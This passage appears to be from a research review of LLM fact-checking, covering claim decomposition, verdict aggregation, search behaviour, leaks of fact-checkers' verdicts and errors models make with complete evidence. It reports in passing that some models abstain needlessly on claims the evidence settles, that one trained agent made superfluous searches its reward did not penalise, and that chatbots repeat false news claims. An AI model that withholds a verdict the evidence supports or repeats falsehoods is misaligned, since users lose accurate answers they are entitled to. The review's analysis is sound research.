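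When Akhter and colleagues had no separate evidence or labels for the parts, splitting did not help on either of two other datasets. F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and barely changed on a set of claims about COVID-19. Splitting a claim but reusing the same search results is therefore more likely to hurt verification than to help it.

#### How finely to split

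Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that the best size for a subclaim depends on the verifier. They measure size as

$$\text{atomicity}=\log_2(\text{number of facts}),$$

so a subclaim with one fact has atomicity 0 and one with four facts has atomicity 2. They measure a verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama3-8B was most confident at one fact per subclaim, while a smaller model trained for the task was most confident at four.

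They then trained a small network to decide when to keep splitting, rewarding it whenever the verifier's confidence rose. The table compares it with FActScore on claims that combine four facts, using Llama3-8B and retrieved evidence.

| Source of the claims | FActScore, confidence | FActScore, accuracy | Trained network, confidence | Trained network, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | 0.622 | 48.3% | 0.633 | 66.4% |
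| ChatGPT | 0.616 | 84.4% | 0.644 | 65.2% |

Confidence rose slightly on both sets, but accuracy rose by 18 points on one and fell by 19 on the other. Lu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 12 points, but that average covers only the PerplexityAI claims. Their ChatGPT results are a concern for HiSS too, because a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split claims into subclaims. They first trained it on examples from a much larger model, then rewarded it for correct formatting, for splits that led the verifier to the right verdict, and for subclaims that met a quality checklist.

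| Splitting method | Subclaims per text | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Lu and colleagues' network | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| The 8B model before training | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| The 8B model after training | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| A 405B model without special training | 8.7 | 71.1 |

Very fine and very coarse splitting both did worse than intermediate splitting, although the coarse method used a different verifier, so that comparison is less fair. Training improved the small model by a modest 2.6 points. The study has no test without splitting, so it shows which splitting methods worked best but not whether splitting was worthwhile.

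Coarse splitting did particularly badly on long chatbot answers that were unsupported. Lu and colleagues' network led to the correct verdict for 94% of supported answers but only 8% of unsupported ones, compared with 61% and 50% for Magomere and colleagues' model. Their explanation is that an unsupported answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a search for the whole answer is less likely to find evidence against the false ones. The verifier then accepts the answer without checking the false parts, much as a model that skips a step would.

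### Lost context and duplicate subclaims

A split can also change what the checker is checking. Hu and colleagues looked at cases in which splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one and found four kinds of error:

- The split leaves out a detail or a relationship, such as cause or contrast.
- A subclaim is ambiguous, for instance because it says "he" without a name.
- The split breaks simple facts into too many pieces or repeats them.
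- A subclaim adds or changes information.

Different methods of splitting claims make different errors. In one example, a paragraph about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, ends by saying that the aircraft's success will depend on several factors. FActScore kept that sentence but produced vague subclaims such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations." VeriScore avoided the vagueness by leaving the sentence out, so it was never checked.

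When the model reviewed and corrected its split, balanced accuracy with FActScore on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. Accuracy without splitting was 65.3%, so most of the improvement only recovered accuracy that splitting had lost.

Repeated subclaims waste searches and make a trace tedious to read. Zhang and Gao think such repetition explains HiSS's lower rating for redundancy, and they suspect greedy decoding is the cause. In Magomere and colleagues' study, annotators rated FActScore high for completeness but almost zero for uniqueness because its subclaims overlapped. Some subclaims were also trivial, such as one stating that a date is a date.

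Splitting errors are not always serious. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found faults in 11 of 120 splits and no invented or missing content. Correcting the poor splits changed the average score across the sample by only 0.006. The statements in those answers may be easier to separate than political claims, which often depend on how their parts relate to each other.

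In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) studied that problem by having small open models divide claims by who, what, when, where, why and how, and find evidence for each part. Sometimes every part has support but the combination doesn't, because the evidence describes different events. The ad that joined Trump's separate remarks about war and nukes is an example.

The proposed remedy is to compare the evidence with the whole claim once more before giving a verdict. The table gives results on 1,000 claims from FEVER. "Backed" is the share of "supported" verdicts for which a separate model judged that the cited text implies the claim.

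| Model | No splitting: accuracy | Backed | Splitting: accuracy | Backed | Splitting and a final check: accuracy | Backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 68.7% | 64.6% | 56.1% | 84.5% | 72.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 81.7% | 47.8% | 69.0% | 59.5% | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 88.7% | 49.7% | 61.1% | 50.5% | 78.7% | 59.3% |

Splitting alone lowered accuracy by 13 to 28 points. The final check recovered much of the loss, but all three models still labelled claims less accurately than without splitting. However, they gave better evidence when they labelled a claim as supported. FEVER claims are short and usually need only one passage, so they are an unfavourable test of splitting. On a dataset that requires several sources, Qwen3-4B did slightly better with splitting and the final check than without splitting.

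HiSS has no separate step for checking whether the answers together support the whole claim. The model could check this when it chooses the label, since the original claim is in the same text, but nothing requires it to.

### Combining the parts into one label

The simplest rule accepts a claim only if every part is true. Lu and colleagues use it, and so do Magomere and colleagues for single sentences. The rule is correct in principle, but wrongly rejecting one part means rejecting the whole claim. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true parts, independently, a true claim with four parts is accepted only $0.95^4$, or 81%, of the time.

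To make the result less sensitive to one mistake, Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the parts' scores and accept the text if it is above 0.5. With scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the mean is

$$\frac{n}{1/p_1+\cdots+1/p_n}.$$

A duplicate subclaim can change the verdict without adding any information. Suppose three true subclaims each score 0.95 and a false one scores 0.2. Their harmonic mean is 0.49, so the program rejects the claim. If the split repeats one of the true subclaims, the mean rises to 0.54 and the program accepts the claim.

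Neither rule can produce "half-true". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two labels, and Akhter, Lu and Magomere and their colleagues also used two for whole claims. HiSS uses six labels on LIAR and has no rule, so the model has to infer from four demonstrations how the answers lead to a label. In one demonstration, both subclaims about Navy lawyers charging Nancy Pelosi with treason are false, and the label is "pants-fire". Two false subclaims could just as well lead to "false", because the two labels differ in how ridiculous the claim is, and the subclaim verdicts don't record that.

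Combining verdicts on the parts of a claim into a verdict on the whole is hard, even when the verdicts on the parts are right. In Akhter and colleagues' best case, the model had the correct label for every subclaim and still reached a macro F1 of only 0.627. Some of the error may come from the data, because annotators labelled the subclaims using articles published within two days of the event, while the labels for the whole rumours come from an earlier project.

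Akhter and colleagues conclude that marking a subclaim "unverified" does less damage than a confident mistake. They compared Qwen's labels for the subclaims with those of a graph neural network, which abstained on 35% of them, against 16% for Qwen. The network recognised only 4% of the false subclaims, compared with Qwen's 31%. Even so, when each subclaim had its own evidence, the final F1 was almost the same with the network's labels (0.584) as with Qwen's (0.596). The conclusion is plausible, but the network's result varied by 0.12 between runs, so the comparison supports it only weakly.

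### Searching too little and too much

*MetaRAG* (2026) asks a search agent a question similar to HiSS's confidence question, whether it has enough knowledge to answer, at each step and uses the reply to study the agent's decisions. It defines an under-search error as a wrong answer that the agent gave before it had enough evidence, or after misusing evidence in a way that should have prompted another search. A right answer reached by luck doesn't count, so ReAct's trace on the spending claim wouldn't be an under-search error.

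Searching too little can greatly reduce accuracy. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions on which some agents found the key evidence and others did not. Agents that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. These questions were too obscure to answer from memory. On a news claim with three possible labels, an agent without evidence would still guess correctly about a third of the time, which makes missing evidence harder to notice.

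But searching more doesn't always turn up more evidence. In the same study, agents that repeated their queries more were slightly less likely to find what they needed. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) also found lower accuracy in runs where the agent repeated a query, wrote an invalid one or didn't search at all.

Training can also teach a model to search unnecessarily. *SAAS* (2026) trained an agent with a reward that depended only on its final answer. The agent increasingly searched for information it could have supplied without searching, and by the end about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence. The reward didn't penalise these searches, so training did little to discourage them.

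Extra searches can cause problems besides wasted money. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. The unanswerable ones concerned the future, rested on a false premise, or left out necessary context, so the right response was to abstain or point out the problem.

| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
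|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstained, unknown answer | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Abstained, false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Abstained, missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Search helped when there was evidence to find, but it made the models abstain less often when there was none. More than half of the overall drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The average rate for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%. The harm to most models was therefore modest, but even without search these eight abstained only about half the time on average.

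Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, right answers rose from 74.1% to 74.6% and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, while the cost of each correct response nearly tripled. The search results mattered more. Models abstained more often when the results indicated that the question had no answer. For a false news claim, a published rebuttal may provide a similar signal, but there won't be one if nobody has investigated the claim.

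*Search Wisely* (2025) attributes both kinds of error to models' poor ability to recognize what they know. In its tests on four small models, answers were more often right when the model had assigned higher probabilities to the words in its search queries. Unlike HiSS, this measure doesn't depend on the model's own description of its confidence.

Training on such measures can make searches more selective. The agent in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* searched less often than HiPRAG, a comparison agent, when uncertainty was low, and about as often when it was high. Its searches also reduced its estimated uncertainty more. HiSS, a 2023 method, was designed to get similar behaviour from a yes-or-no question and four examples.

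## Errors that remain once the evidence is found

Better searching helps only if the model draws the right verdict from what it finds. Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether models can do this. One concludes that models mainly lack good information, while in the other a model made most of its mistakes when it had all the necessary evidence.

### Models that received the fact-checkers' verdict

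*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information".

Without outside information, the models did badly. Their macro F1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) ranged from 0.14 for the smallest Llama model to 0.38 for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4o gave the exact rating for 27% of the claims, less than the 31% it would have got right by answering "false" every time.

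Reasoning models were only slightly better than standard ones on average. o1 scored 0.12 above GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 0.06 above DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini 0.01 above GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 below Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeVerna and colleagues report an average gain of 0.06, but this excludes the Gemini pair, and the average over all four pairs is 0.04.

They also tested web search and a database of PolitiFact's own articles. GPT-3.5 had summarised about 24,000 of the articles, and a program gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. The table shows macro F1 with six summaries.

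| Model | Claim only | With web search | With summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by about 0.35, but both Gemini models scored slightly lower with it. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, so they may have barely used the search results.

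The summaries raised F1 by 233% on average, but that average gives a lot of weight to models that started near zero. One Llama model's rise from 0.15 to 0.66 counts as 351%, while the rise from 0.76 to 0.92 for GPT-4o with search counts as only 21%. Still, most models reached 0.8 or more with the summaries. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the key limitation is access to the right information, not how models reason about it.

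The experiment doesn't establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, the six closest summaries included the one for the article on that very claim, and it usually ranked first. A program could have scored well without understanding politics by copying the verdict from the top summary. The results therefore show that models can find and use someone else's verdict, but not whether they could have reached it from the same facts.

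Removing the label would not have been enough to test this, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to focus on each article's main conclusion. A fair test would supply the evidence without any sentence that gives away the ruling. *Recon, Answer, Verify* includes a dataset of 2,982 PolitiFact claims that could be used for this. People removed analysis written after the claim and other hints about the verdict.

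The models didn't always copy the verdict correctly either. GPT-4o with search and summaries recognised only 64% of the 821 claims rated Pants on Fire, so it missed about 296. The database search failed for only about 120 claims in the whole test, so in most of the 296 cases the model had the words "Pants on Fire" in its prompt and still gave another label, usually "false", judging by its errors on that label. It apparently applied its own distinction between "false" and "ridiculous" instead of the verdict it was given.

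### Fact-checks already online

The web search results have a similar problem. Without the summaries, the two GPT search models linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim they were checking in 44% and 46% of their answers. They may have read the article for other answers without linking to it.

When Quelle and Bovet removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results, GPT-4 gave the exact rating slightly less often with search than without. When GPT-4o could read those pages, its accuracy rose from 27% to 77%. The models and claims were different, but that probably doesn't explain so large a contrast. Most of the gain probably came from reading the ratings. In Tian and colleagues' test, blocking PolitiFact's site lowered GPT-4's score by only a few points, but the model had to choose only between true and false. Ordinary news coverage is often enough to decide between those two, but it rarely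 contains enough to separate "half-true" from "mostly-true".

Finding an existing fact-check is good for someone using a chatbot. It is a problem only when a researcher treats the score as a measure of how well the model would check a claim that nobody has checked.

Removing fact-checking sites still leaves some pages published after the claim. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much these later pages help on AVeriTeC. They worked out publication dates for the evidence where they could and gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence per claim. One version used only evidence from the day of the claim or earlier, while the other allowed evidence from any date.

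| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, evidence from any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier evidence available | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| No earlier evidence available | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The overall gain from later evidence was 6.3 points, but much of it came from claims for which the model otherwise had nothing to read. On the other claims, the gain was 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because they also had to exclude pages they could not date. The effect was close to zero on a second dataset, where few pages were published after the claims.

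Hindsight can change which verdict is correct. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts that said COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it began to allow them again. A model that checks an old claim with today's web has an easier task than the original fact-checker had, and sometimes it is answering a different question.

### Fact-checks in the training data

A model may also have memorised how a story turned out. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan had Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders and had it judge them again. The share of true claims it judged correctly fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because the model also rejected more of the false claims, which made up about two-thirds of the set.

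They attribute most of the drop to memory, because GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended before most of these claims appeared, did not show it. But GPT-2-XL is also far less capable, which weakens the comparison, and replacing the names can make a claim impossible to check. One altered claim reads, in effect, that some country has developed a vaccine to fight some person, because the program had mistaken COVID-19 for a name. A model could reject that claim without having memorised anything. The test does show that the model's verdicts depended heavily on what it had learned about the people and places named, but it can't separate ordinary background knowledge from memory of a published verdict.

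Memory also seems to help less with exact ratings. PolitiFact's archive has been online for years, and the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested were probably trained on much of it, yet none got above 42% accuracy without search. Training on a fact-check evidently doesn't help as much as having it in the prompt.

### Wrong verdicts with complete evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 judge 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from its harder successor, FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. They tracked which evidence reached the model, which read up to eight passages per claim. It returned a verdict, an assessment of each passage and a written justification. A program then checked the reply against a set of rules and changed the verdict to "not enough information" if the reply broke one.

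In the first experiment, the model searched very small stores that contained only evidence chosen by the datasets' annotators. Of the 293 claims, 228 had such evidence, and one search returned all of it for 226. The final verdict was still wrong for 62.

| What went wrong | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence did not make it into the eight passages | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The model gave no usable answer | 0 | 3 | 1 |
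| The model had all the evidence, but the verdict was wrong | 8 | 15 | 33 |
| Claims with evidence | 66 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 62 errors, 56 occurred when the system had the complete evidence. This proportion is a poor guide to fact-checking in general, because the evidence stores were so small that the search could cause hardly any errors. A more useful result is that the system got a third of the AVeriTeC claims wrong even with everything the annotators had used. The passages were also unusually helpful, since they were the annotators' own answers, which can state the fact-checker's conclusion.

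Of the 56 errors, 33 were needless abstentions, in which the final verdict was "not enough information" although the annotators had marked the claim as supported or refuted. The model itself abstained in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the program changed to "not enough information".

#### When the model abstains

In most cases where the model itself abstained, it did not make an inference that the annotators had accepted. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the model did not conclude from this that it wasn't a horror film. It also did not reject the claim that benzodiazepines are a genre of music, even though they were described as a class of drugs.

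On AVeriTeC, four of the eight abstentions concerned stories from satirical or fabricated news sites. The model replied that the passages did not contain information about whether the event had happened. In the other four, it did not take a further step, such as dividing one count by another to check a percentage.

Some of this caution is defensible. A science-fiction film can also be a horror film, and a satirical site could in principle report something true. But a human fact-checker who traced a story to a satirical site and found no other source for it would call it false. A prompt that said which inferences are allowed might fix many of these cases. (Anthropic's Claude proposed these finer categories after reading the model's replies, and nobody has independently checked them. The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.)

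#### When the verdict contradicts the reasoning

In five of the 18 overruled cases, the model reasoned correctly and then entered the wrong label. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions of workers. The model found the sentence about the holiday honouring those contributions, marked it as refuting the claim, and concluded in its justification that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no passage to support that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

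All five errors changed "refuted" to "supported". At least two of the claims contained a negation, which may have led the model to label the fact instead of the claim. The program could have corrected all five by using the model's assessments of the passages instead of abstaining.

More than one model makes this error. Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical passages to ten models from eight families, with up to 122 billion parameters. Eight of the ten sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted all their own confident assessments. This happened in 27 replies, and in 19 of them the assessments supported the correct label.

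#### When a rule overturns the right verdict

The most harmful rule was meant to catch misattributed quotations. If a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checked whether the passages established who had made the statement and when. This rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

Two of those seven claims did not report anyone's words. One was about the date on which the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared". The other was that 35% of revenue goes to states in Nigeria, and the program treated the noun "states" as a verb.

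Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten changes made a right verdict wrong, five made a wrong verdict right, and nine replaced one wrong verdict with another. On AVeriTeC, accuracy fell from 71% to 65%, slightly below the score for answering "refuted" every time. In these cases the model had given an answer and the program had withdrawn it, but someone who looked only at the final verdicts would have concluded that the model was too cautious.

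The rules reduced the number of correct verdicts for seven of the ten models compared, increased it for two and left it unchanged for one. The comparison used all the rules except the one for quotations. The rules still have a purpose, because a reader can't check a verdict without a supporting passage, but they need testing like any other part of the system.

### The same claims with a much larger store

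In the second experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues had the same model check the same claims against all of Wikipedia, or for AVeriTeC against a large collection of archived web pages for each claim. They compared a single search with three more elaborate methods:

- **The gate:** the model looks at the results and decides whether to search again for a missing fact.
- **The ledger:** the model writes up to three questions, searches for each, and follows up on those that remain open.
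- **The tool agent:** the model chooses its own searches and decides which pages to read, much as in ReAct.

| Method (accuracy in %) | FEVER, small → full | FEVER 2.0, small → full | AVeriTeC, small → full | Model calls per claim, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0 → 62.0 | 74.2 → 57.0 | 65.0 → 36.0 | About 1 |
| Gate | 81.0 → 65.0 | 68.8 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 81.0 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 37.0 | About 4.6 |
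| Tool agent | 80.0 → 66.0 | 66.7 → 51.6 | 65.0 → 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

With a single search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and the other methods recovered at most a small part of the loss. A fourth method, which fed each answer into the next question, had already lost 14 to 23 points in the small stores, partly because the 9B model often failed to complete the plan in the required format.

On the two Wikipedia datasets, the loss came almost entirely from claims labelled "not enough information". The single search got 49 of these 65 claims right in the small stores and only 14 in the full one. In the small stores, there was often nothing on the claim's subject, so it was easy to abstain. Wikipedia nearly always had a related page, and the model then gave a definite verdict. The same model that abstained too often with complete evidence abstained too rarely with evidence that was only related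 to the claim. (Some of these definite verdicts may have been reasonable, since nobody checked whether the pages supported them.)

The search was a serious problem on AVeriTeC. Only 39 claims had collections containing every page the annotators cited, and the single search returned a passage from every cited page for just six of those claims. Across all three datasets, the model made 90 errors with the single search on claims that had evidence. In 65 of these cases, some of the evidence was either missing from the store or not found by the search, and in only 20 did the model have all of it. The true number may be lower than 20, because for AVeriTeC any passage from a cited page counted as evidence, even if it wasn't the relevant one.

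### How far these results can be trusted

Small differences between the methods mean little because the model didn't always give the same answer twice. Pavlíček and colleagues used greedy decoding and a fixed random seed, but when they repeated the single search in the small stores with identical prompts, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. In the full stores, 32 changed, and accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6% between the two runs. This 5.4-point drop is as large as most of the gaps between methods in the table.

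They suspected that the way their server reloaded the model and reused stored text had affected the results, so they reran the full-store comparison with the model loaded only once. The gate then scored 1.0, 4.3 and 1.0 points higher than the single search on the three datasets. The agent scored 6 and 7 points higher on FEVER and AVeriTeC and 3 points lower on FEVER 2.0, all within the margin of error. Repeated searching may therefore help a little.

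The team had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, and had read the errors on many of them when writing earlier rules. They warn that this could have affected the accuracy figures and the comparisons between methods, and they call their negative findings exploratory. They therefore tested the single search and the agent on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The agent scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher, and used almost nine model calls per claim. This makes a large benefit from the agent unlikely on Wikipedia claims, but the team did not run a second test on AVeriTeC.

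The biggest limitation is that the model is small, with 9 billion parameters. A stronger one might plan better searches and draw more of the necessary inferences. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, another model got 87.3% of 63 AVeriTeC claims right when it had the annotators' evidence. But the larger models in the ten-model comparison did not abstain less. Every model abstained on some of the 215 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, from 17 claims for the 9B model to 82 for the model that abstained most. The researchers had not checked whether the passages given to the models contained all the evidence, so some of these abstentions may have been right.

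The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. DeVerna and colleagues gave models the answer, and most could use it, whereas Pavlíček and colleagues gave a small model facts from which it had to infer the answer, and it failed on about a third of real claims. With large collections, failing to find the evidence became the more common problem, which supports part of DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion. But better access to evidence would not have corrected the errors the model made when the evidence was already in its prompt.

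### Ten errors from another system

A small sample from a different system suggests that search is a bigger source of errors. In *Trification*, Barik, Shou and colleagues (2025) had a model plan all its checks in advance and arrange them in a graph, so that one check could use the results of another. They examined ten claims that the system got wrong and attributed seven errors to the search engine and three to ambiguous claims.

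With only ten cases, the 95% interval for the share caused by search runs from 40% to 89%. In four of the seven cases attributed to search, the search found evidence that contradicted the dataset's label, and at least one of those labels looks like a mistake. The dataset labels the claim that Gregg Rolie is *not* a keyboardist as supported, but Rolie played keyboards in Santana and Journey, as the search reported. Only three of the ten are clear cases of missing evidence. In one, the system confirmed that Arthur Noss was a gunner but not that he had served in the two battles the claim named.

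A model can also check the wrong statement when a claim is ambiguous. One such claim was that there were 331 episodes of the TV series in which Julianna Margulies played Carol Hathaway. The system took this to mean that Margulies had appeared in all 331.

### Errors outside the two categories

Most of these errors are neither fact hallucinations nor omitted steps.

| Error | Fact hallucination | Omitted step |
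|---|---|---|
| The model adds a fact that its source does not support | Yes | No |
| The model never looks into one part of the claim | No | Yes |
| The model has two counts but does not work out the percentage | No | Yes |
| The model searches for a fact and does not find it | Only if it then makes one up | Debatable |
| The model has the evidence but will not draw an ordinary inference | No | No |
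| The model enters a verdict that contradicts its reasoning | No | No |
| A program overturns the model's right verdict | No | No |
| The model confuses neighbouring ratings | No | No |
| The model misunderstands the claim | No | No |

At most four of the 33 needless abstentions, those that lacked an arithmetic or similar step, would count as omitted steps. The other 29 fit neither category. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check the justifications for invented facts, so some of those replies may also contain one, but it would not explain the abstention.

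This may help explain why more than 82% of HiSS's errors in 2023 involved neither invented facts nor skipped checks. HiSS had no rules that could overturn a verdict and could not abstain, but it did have to choose among neighbouring ratings and draw its own conclusion from the answers it had collected. A model can get both wrong even when it avoids those two failures.

### Newer models with the evidence supplied

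Stronger models also make mistakes when they have the evidence. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false health claims that each cite a real study and misrepresent it. The models judged each claim first from memory and then with the study's full text. The last three columns show results for a long prompt with detailed instructions for checking the claim.

| Model | Rejected, from memory | Rejected, study and short prompt | Rejected, study and long prompt | Accepted, long prompt | Abstained, long prompt |
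|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 32.5% | 74.6% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 19.8% | 44.6% | 38.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 2.8% |

All three models rejected more of the false claims when they could not read the study. This doesn't show that reading it made them worse fact-checkers, because every claim in the test was false and a model that distrusted all health claims would get a perfect score. The models may also have remembered the published reviews of these claims. The study contains real findings that resemble the claim, which may make the claim look better supported than it is. The effect of the prompt is easier to interpret. With the same evidence, GPT-5 rejected more than twice as many claims when its instructions were more detailed.

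Ghafoor and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind some of the correct verdicts. About 6% of GPT-5's arguments contained something the study did not support, and another 12% were accurate but did not fully justify the verdict. Unsupported content appeared in 6% of Claude Opus 4.7's arguments and 9% of Qwen3-32B's. These are among the closest recent figures to a count of fact hallucinations in fact-checking, but they are uncertain. An automatic check flagged about 18% of GPT-5's arguments, and one of the researchers, who knew which model had written them, then cleared most of those.

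Newer models sometimes add more unsupported facts than older ones. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites Vectara's leaderboard, which measures how often models hallucinate when summarising a supplied document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Summarising a document is a different task from checking a claim, but both require the model to stay within its source.

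The best result with supplied evidence is much more encouraging. In *SciTrue* (2026), a group of models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 reached 96.2% on scientific claims scored in pairs. An audit attributed most of the remaining errors to the benchmark rather than the models. However, the system also used the pairing to help choose labels, which would not be possible with a news claim. The order of the claims in the released data also revealed the labels, a leak that the team found and corrected. Strong models can evidently judge clear evidence very well when the question is narrow, but this result does not show how well they would separate "half-true" from "mostly-false".

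### Current accuracy on real claims

Results on real claims are lower, though few of them cover the strongest models. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to estimate how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. Macro F1 was about 0.70 with the half-true claims left out and the other ratings reduced to true and false. The model correctly labelled 92% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52% of the true and mostly true ones. With a different set of scores and a different threshold, the figures were 91% and 66%.

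Search doesn't reliably help newer models either, at least with general questions. In *WildSEEK* (2026), turning on search changed the factuality scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by less than 0.03, and Claude's score fell. These models may be able to answer most such questions without search, but they are less likely to be able to check a claim from this week that way.

Chatbots still repeat false news stories. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 of them, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, on ten false claims. They repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. With only ten claims, the figure could easily differ for another set, and six chatbots did better when NPR and NewsGuard tested them that August.

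People on social media often ask a chatbot to check a post in public. An early version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared chatbots' answers with professional fact-checkers' ratings of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0%. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that in a later sample of 188 posts, Grok's agreement was 57.9%, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Even with only three labels to choose from (true, uncertain and false), the fact-checkers disagreed on about two posts in five, so a model that disagrees with one of them has not necessarily made a mistake.
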